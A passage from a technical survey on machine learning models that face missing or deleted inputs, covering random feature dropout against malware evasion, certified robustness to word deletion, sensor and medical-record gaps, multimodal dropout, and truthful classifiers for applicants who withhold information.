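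In the malware experiment, the attacker could add up to 10 of 10,000 recorded events to a malicious program's log but could not remove any. A standard network detected 30.0% of the altered programs. With random feature nullification at a rate of 80%, detection rose to 62.3%, while accuracy on unaltered programs fell only from 94.0% to 93.1%. Ordinary dropout detected just 14.0%, fewer than the standard network, although it helped a little on MNIST. Wang and colleagues describe ordinary dropout as acting mainly on hidden units, so the malware result is not a clean test of random feature dropout.

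A vote over many masks would turn this defence into a fairly weak form of randomized ablation. At a deletion rate of 80%, even a unanimous vote guarantees the prediction against only 3 changed features, while the attacker in the experiment could change 10. The limit is 3 because $0.8^3$ is just above one half and $0.8^4$ is below it.

Two later papers tested the defence. One of them, *HashTran-DNN* (2018), used four attacks that add features to Android malware and concluded that random feature nullification was not effective against any of them, although it did raise detection somewhat. Under one attack, with up to 10 added features, an undefended network detected 58.4% of the malware and the randomised network detected 68.7%. Under another, with up to 30 added features, the rates were 0.6% and 12.2%. A network given adversarial training, which uses simulated attacks and so resembles worst-case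 training, detected over 98% in both tests. However, that network had the advantage of training on one of the four attacks, and the nullification rate in the randomised network averaged only 30%, far below the 80% that Wang and colleagues preferred.

The other test included attacks that remove features. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) found that 96.1% of malicious apps evaded a network with random feature nullification when the attacker removed the most incriminating features. This is weak evidence about the defence, because their version already missed 85.6% of the malware with no attack at all. Their result for adversarial training is more informative. The training cut the success rate of one attack that adds features from 100% to 27.5%, but every app still evaded detection when the attacker removed features instead.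 The dataset had only 398 apps, but the result fits the theory of worst-case training, which guarantees protection only against the changes the simulated adversary can make.

### Certificates for text

With text, unlike images, an attacker can change the input's length. *CERT-ED* (2024) describes an adaptation of randomized ablation to text that certifies against a fixed number of word substitutions, and points out that inserting a single word voids this certificate. The insertion shifts every later word by one place, so nearly every position changes.

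Deleting words and closing the gaps solves this problem. If an attacker inserts "not" into a review, every random copy that drops that word could also have come from the original review. Random deletion can therefore certify a text against insertions and substitutions as well as deletions. *Text-CRS* (2023) includes a certificate specifically for word deletion, also based on deleting words at random.

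*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. A fixed rate of 90% leaves about 20 words of a 200-word review but only about one word of a ten-word headline. On four language tasks, adapting the rate increased the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude over fixed rates, with little or no loss of accuracy. This increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 there are more than $10^{31}$ ways to substitute just five words in a 200-word text.

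### Proving that confidence does not rise

The certificates so far prove that a prediction stays the same when someone changes part of the input. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines predictions that stay the same when they shouldn't, in networks that predict whether a second sentence follows from a first. One network's confidence that "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy" follows from a longer description of the scene rose from 86.4% to 91.9% after some words of that description were deleted. For a fifth of the test examples in SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, at least 78% of the words in the first sentence could be deleted without lowering the network's confidence. A network that barely uses the first sentence is probably relying on accidental cues in the second.

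Welbl and colleagues therefore ask for a proof that no deletion makes the network more confident in its original answer $\hat y$:

$$P(\hat y \mid x') \le P(\hat y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ obtained by deleting words from } x$$

This requirement allows the prediction to change, which randomized ablation is designed to prevent. It is modest because deleting evidence should seldom increase confidence, though they mention exceptions such as removing "somewhat". A network that ignored its input would also pass, so the test is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

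The number of possible deletions doubles with each word, so the proof uses *interval bound propagation*. This method works layer by layer, calculating a lower and an upper limit for every internal value across all the shortened sentences, without running the network on each one. If the upper limit on the final probability is no higher than the original probability, the requirement holds for every deletion. The limits are certain, not estimated from samples, but they are often too wide. For example, if $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1, the method gives $2a - b$ a range of −1 to 2, but if $a$ and $b$ are always equal, the true range is only 0 to 1. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a harmful deletion exists.

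*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) explains that standard interval methods also assume an input of fixed length. Welbl and colleagues had to work out separately how the network redistributes its attention (the weight it gives to each word) when words are deleted. Their derivation applies to one fairly small type of network.

With standard training, deleting words provably could not increase the network's confidence on 2.8% of the SNLI test examples. Training the network to keep the calculated limits narrow raised this share to 18.4%, which left more than four fifths of the examples unproven.

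## How inputs go missing in practice

A dropout rate or deletion budget is useful only if it resembles the way inputs will go missing when the model is used. Field data is available for comparison on camera faults and gaps in medical records, while the experiments described here simulate the behaviour of attackers and people who hide information.

### Features that fail one at a time

Pixels in a camera sensor fail almost independently. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) reviews measurements of defects that appear as cameras age. The defects accumulate at a constant rate, and the times between them fit the pattern expected of independent events. One measured rate was 0.035 new defects per month for each megapixel. At that rate, a 10-megapixel camera would gain about 42 defective pixels in ten years, or 0.0004% of the total.

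Radiation in space does more damage. *On-Orbit Degradation of Solar Instruments* (2013) reports that hot pixels, which give readings that are too high, covered about 1.5% of the imaging area of one solar instrument by April 2012. *Modelling dark current and hot pixels in imaging sensors* (2017) found that 0.19% of the pixels in an astronomical camera were very hot and another 1.3% were moderately hot.

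Random dropout matches these faults, but the faults remove a far smaller share of inputs than the MNIST experiments did. In those experiments, dropout training was consistently ahead only when more than 10% of pixels were missing, so at 1.5% the choice of training probably matters little.

Broken pixels stay broken, so operators can map them. The solar instrument's operators passed such a map to the software that corrects the images. A developer who has such a map can train a model with exactly those pixels missing, so random dropout is most useful for faults that nobody has found yet.

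Random dropout would also suit Van der Maaten and colleagues' search engine, which skips features that take too long to compute, if the delays were independent. But if one overloaded server computes several features, they will probably all be late together.

### Features that disappear together

Cameras lose pixels in groups too. A fault in the sensor's readout electronics can blank or saturate a whole row or column, according to *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025). Even at $q = 0.5$, independent deletion blanks a given row of a 28-pixel-wide digit image only about once in 270 million draws.

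Hospitals produce larger gaps because they buy different genetic tests. *SHIFT*, which predicts cancer patients' survival, was trained on lung cancer records covering 197 genes. One American group of 102 patients had results for only 22 of those genes, so the same 175 were missing from every record. SHIFT's default masking in training hides at most half the genes (98).

The table shows how the results changed with that upper limit. The C-index is roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of survival, so random ranking would score about 0.5. Each value is calculated from the combined predictions of five models.

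| Upper limit on genes hidden in training | C-index, all 197 genes available | C-index, 175 genes missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | 0.555 |
| A quarter | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| Half | 0.602 | 0.570 |
| Three quarters | 0.512 | 0.542 |
| All | 0.544 | 0.536 |

Masking up to half the genes during training helped slightly with the real gap, although it never hid as many as 175 genes. Raising the limit to all the genes made it possible to hide that many, but the results got worse. With about 100 patients in each test group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

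Random masking reproduces the amount of missing data here but not the pattern, a limitation noted in the paper. Worst-case training fits no better, because an adversary allowed to delete 175 genes could remove nearly everything useful. A hospital presumably keeps the genes that its doctors find most informative, so losing the rest may do less harm than losing genes at random. A developer who knows which tests each hospital uses could hide each hospital's missing genes together during training, as in block dropout.

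Masking also helped when no features were missing. For glioblastoma, a brain cancer, every hospital had measured the same 36 features, yet masking raised the C-index from 0.548 to 0.583 in one outside group and from 0.501 to 0.567 in another. Part of the benefit of random deletion seems to come from reducing overfitting, as in the experiments on complete data with linear classifiers.

Sometimes a whole source of data is missing. *MIST* (Yavuz, Kahya and colleagues, 2026) combines genetic data with microscope slides of the tumour. Of the 532 glioblastoma patients in its training data, 276 had both, 112 had only slides and 144 had only genetic data. Training hides up to half of each patient's genetic features and leaves out the slides with probability 0.3. However, every patient in the outside test groups had both slides and genetic data, and the competing methods that combine the two used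 the same masking, so the comparison can't show how much dropping slides in training helps when slides are missing.

### What it costs to prepare for a missing source

In *AffectVerse*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly for a system that recognises emotions from video, sound and text. They varied how often training dropped a whole source and recorded the gap between the system's scores with complete and incomplete input. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the score with a source missing relative to the complete-input score of the system trained without dropout.

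| Dropout rate | Change in score, complete input | Gap when a source is missing | Relative score, source missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.12 | −5.12 |
| 0.15 | −0.57 | about 1.9 | about −2.5 |
| 0.30 | −1.95 | 0.66 | −2.61 |

Raising the dropout rate from 0.15 to 0.30 narrowed the gap between complete input and input with a missing source, but only because the score on complete input fell. The score with a source missing did not improve. On these figures, a rate of 0.15 gives a better average score than no dropout when a source is missing in more than about 18% of cases. Below that, the loss on complete input outweighs the gain.

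Zhao and colleagues also tested the system with either sound or video removed from every clip and the text left in place. Its average score over nine benchmarks was 77.3% with everything available, 74.7% without video and 74.4% without sound. The worst case is therefore 74.4% for an adversary who can remove only sound or video and must remove the same one from every clip. An adversary who could choose separately for each clip might do more damage, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

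When a source of input goes missing, a model trained only on complete data can do worse than one that never saw that source. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on text and images, then removed every image from the test data. Across 27 combinations of network and dataset, the F1 score fell by an average of 4.74 points, and in one case by 20.29. In 26 of the 27, the network did worse than one trained on text alone.

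The usual remedy is to train on the expected loss. Sui and colleagues trained three networks on a dataset for judging whether a sentence follows from a picture, using both complete examples and examples without the image. This raised the scores without images by 13.6, 2.2 and 4.4 points and lowered the scores on complete input by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Unlike in the sensor-fusion experiment, only one source could fail here, so random and worst-case training differ little.

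### When the pattern changes after training

Even a mask that matches the training data can become outdated. Hospitals change what they record, and new regulations change what banks report. *MIRRAMS* (July 2025) simulates such changes on ten tabular datasets by setting the share of missing values to 0%, 15% or 30%, separately for training and testing. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 50%.

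XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, scored 91.2% when trained and tested on complete data. When 30% of the test values were missing, its score fell to 75.3%. Training on data with 30% missing raised this to 86.2%. MIRRAMS hides 20% of the values at random in a second copy of each training record. It trains the model to predict the correct label for both copies and, when the model is confident about the first copy, to give the same answer for the second. After training on otherwise complete data, its score fell only from 91.9% on complete test data to 87.6% with 30% missing.

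These figures are for values whose chance of being missing depended only on values that remained visible. When that chance also depended on the missing values themselves, MIRRAMS scored 87.9%. The benefit of training with independent masking therefore extended to gaps that were less random. But the simulation based the gaps on randomly weighted combinations of the values, regardless of what the model relied on, so it is weak evidence about deliberate deletion.

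Too much extra masking did little harm. Across the three datasets in this comparison, going beyond the best rate lowered performance by at most about one point, a smaller drop than SHIFT's when its limit rose above half. On a dataset about which chemicals biodegrade, with 15% of values missing in training and 30% in testing, the AUC rose from 85.2% without extra masking to 89.3% when a further 30% of values were hidden during training, then slipped to 89.2% at 40%. With 30% missing in training and 15% in testing, it was 89.3% without extra masking, 89.9% at 10% and 89.0% at 40%. Extra masking was more useful when the test data had more gaps than the training data, which fits the paper's mismatch explanation.

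None of SHIFT, MIRRAMS or AffectVerse was tested with missing inputs chosen separately for each example to do the most harm. Their results support random masking for gaps in hospital data and lost sources, but don't show whether it helps against an adversary.

### Applicants who hide bad scores

In strategic withholding, the classifier itself affects which inputs go missing. In an admissions example from Krishnaswamy and colleagues, each SAT or ACT score is either high or low. If applicants reported every score, the college would want to accept anyone with a high SAT score and anyone who took only the ACT and scored high, but reject those with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. Applicants in that last group can hide their SAT scores, and the college then can't distinguish them from people who never took the SAT.

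The college must therefore treat both groups alike. With the probabilities in the example, the best policy is to reject both, including the strong candidates who took only the ACT. If everyone had taken both tests, the college could reject incomplete applications, so withholding is a problem only because some data are missing for innocent reasons.

A classifier is *truthful* if hiding information never helps. If $f(x)$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, this means

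$$f(x) \ge f(x') \quad \text{whenever } x' \text{ is } x \text{ with some features hidden}$$

Restricting the search to truthful classifiers doesn't reduce accuracy if applicants always choose their best report. For any classifier $f$, the college can build a truthful one that accepts an applicant whenever $f$ would accept some version of the application with features hidden. This classifier admits the same people without their needing to hide anything.

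Krishnaswamy and colleagues propose three ways to train one:

- **MINCUT** treats every possible application as a point in a network and splits the points into accepted and rejected with the fewest errors. It rules out any split that accepts a partial application but rejects the full one. The result is optimal if the college knows how common each kind of applicant is. With many features, however, most new applications match nothing in the training data, and the method rejects them.
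- **Hill-climbing** trains several classifiers, each on its own small set of features, and accepts an applicant if any of them does. A classifier rejects anyone who lacks a feature it needs. The method retrains each one in turn on the applicants that all the others reject, until the total error stops falling.
- **Incentive-compatible logistic regression** gives every feature a value of zero or more and allows no negative weights. A hidden feature counts as zero, so hiding it can't raise the score. To use a feature that counts against an applicant, such as debt, the developer adds a reversed copy that is high when debt is low. An applicant who hides the debt loses the credit from both copies.

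### Results on credit data

The experiments used credit records from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan, with equal numbers of good and bad applicants. The researchers removed 20% of the values at random to represent data missing without any intent to deceive. They tested each classifier on honest applicants and on simulated applicants who hid whichever values they needed to hide to be accepted.

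The table compares two versions of logistic regression that used all the features, divided into categories. The ordinary version replaces each missing value with a typical one.

| Dataset | Ordinary, honest applicants | Ordinary, strategic applicants | Incentive-compatible, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
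| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Truthfulness lowered the classifier's performance by 0.4 to 3 points when applicants were honest and raised it by 8 to 27 points when they were strategic. On the Polish and Taiwanese data, the ordinary classifier did no better than guessing when applicants were strategic.

The other two methods worked better with few features. With four features, hill-climbing was the most consistent of the three, with accuracies between 63.9% and 79.2%. MINCUT did no better than chance on any of the four datasets when it used every feature without dividing them into categories.

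Filling in missing inputs with typical values sometimes worked well by accident. With four features, the ordinary classifier lost only half a point on the Australian data, because the typical values counted against applicants, so they had little reason to hide anything. A developer can't rely on this, since the typical values depend on who is in the training data.

The applicants in these tests knew the classifier and always made the best choice, which real applicants may not manage. But keeping the classifier secret is not a reliable defence. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) prove in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that secrecy can worsen the decision-maker's results when people can respond only to an average of past classifiers. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the decision-maker instead chooses how much to reveal about the classifier.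 A truthful classifier gives applicants no reason to withhold features, because disclosing all of them is the best choice even for someone who knows nothing else about the classifier.

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) examines people who decide whether to apply based on how they expect the classifier to judge them. Those who don't apply in effect withhold every feature.

### Neither chance nor the worst case

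Suppose the error is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The three kinds of deletion then lead to different training objectives:

| Who chooses the mask | Error for a qualified applicant | Error for an unqualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Average over masks | Average over masks |
| Worst-case adversary | Largest over masks | Largest over masks |
| The applicant | Smallest over masks | Largest over masks |

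Only unqualified applicants behave like an adversary. A qualified applicant helps the classifier by picking the report most likely to lead to the right decision. Worst-case training may therefore give up accuracy to guard against deletions that no applicant would choose.

Training for features that go missing by chance can work badly when people choose what to withhold. One method in the credit experiments trains a separate classifier for each combination of available features, which makes good use of the remaining features when others are missing by chance. With four features, it was the most accurate method on the Australian data when applicants were honest, at 80.8%. When they were strategic, its accuracy fell to 54.5%, because they could choose the most lenient classifier by withholding features. Random feature dropout with missing-value markers carries a similar risk, since it trains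 one model to classify each person using whatever features remain.

Truthfulness doesn't require redundancy either. A lender that bases loan approvals on one number, and rejects anyone who doesn't report it, gives applicants no reason to hide it. But if the system that supplies the number fails, the lender rejects everyone. Truthful classifiers also tend to disadvantage people with incomplete records. Krishnaswamy and colleagues compare these people to immigrants with no credit history and consider the disadvantage partly inevitable, because if anyone could be accepted with no information, everyone could.

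*Strategic Representation* (2022) studies how to predict despite withheld inputs, rather than how to prevent the withholding. In its setting, however, an online platform chooses what to show its users, and the users make the decision.

### Attackers who remove evidence

A spammer, like an applicant, wants to be accepted. Krishnaswamy and colleagues describe their problem as an attack by someone who knows the classifier and can only remove features.

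Their solution doesn't transfer well to spam, because a deleted word, unlike a debt left off a loan application, leaves no visible gap. For the filter to be truthful, "hurricane" could never count as evidence of spam. The filter would have to rely entirely on words that suggest a message is legitimate, and spammers can add those.

A deletion budget is a more practical assumption here, since a spammer who removes too many words no longer has a message to send. Worst-case training matches this threat best, and the developer could apply the deletions only to the spam examples. The right budget depends on how many words spammers remove in practice. The earlier experiments on spam and malware don't show this because their deletions were simulated.

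Physical attacks on sensors are easier to list. Someone who covers a car's camera or blinds it with a bright light removes one whole source of input, and a car has only a few. Developers can test the loss of each source, as Zhao and colleagues did with sound and video, and train for the loss that does the most harm. Treating the attack as deletion is wrong if the attacker can also feed the sensor false readings.
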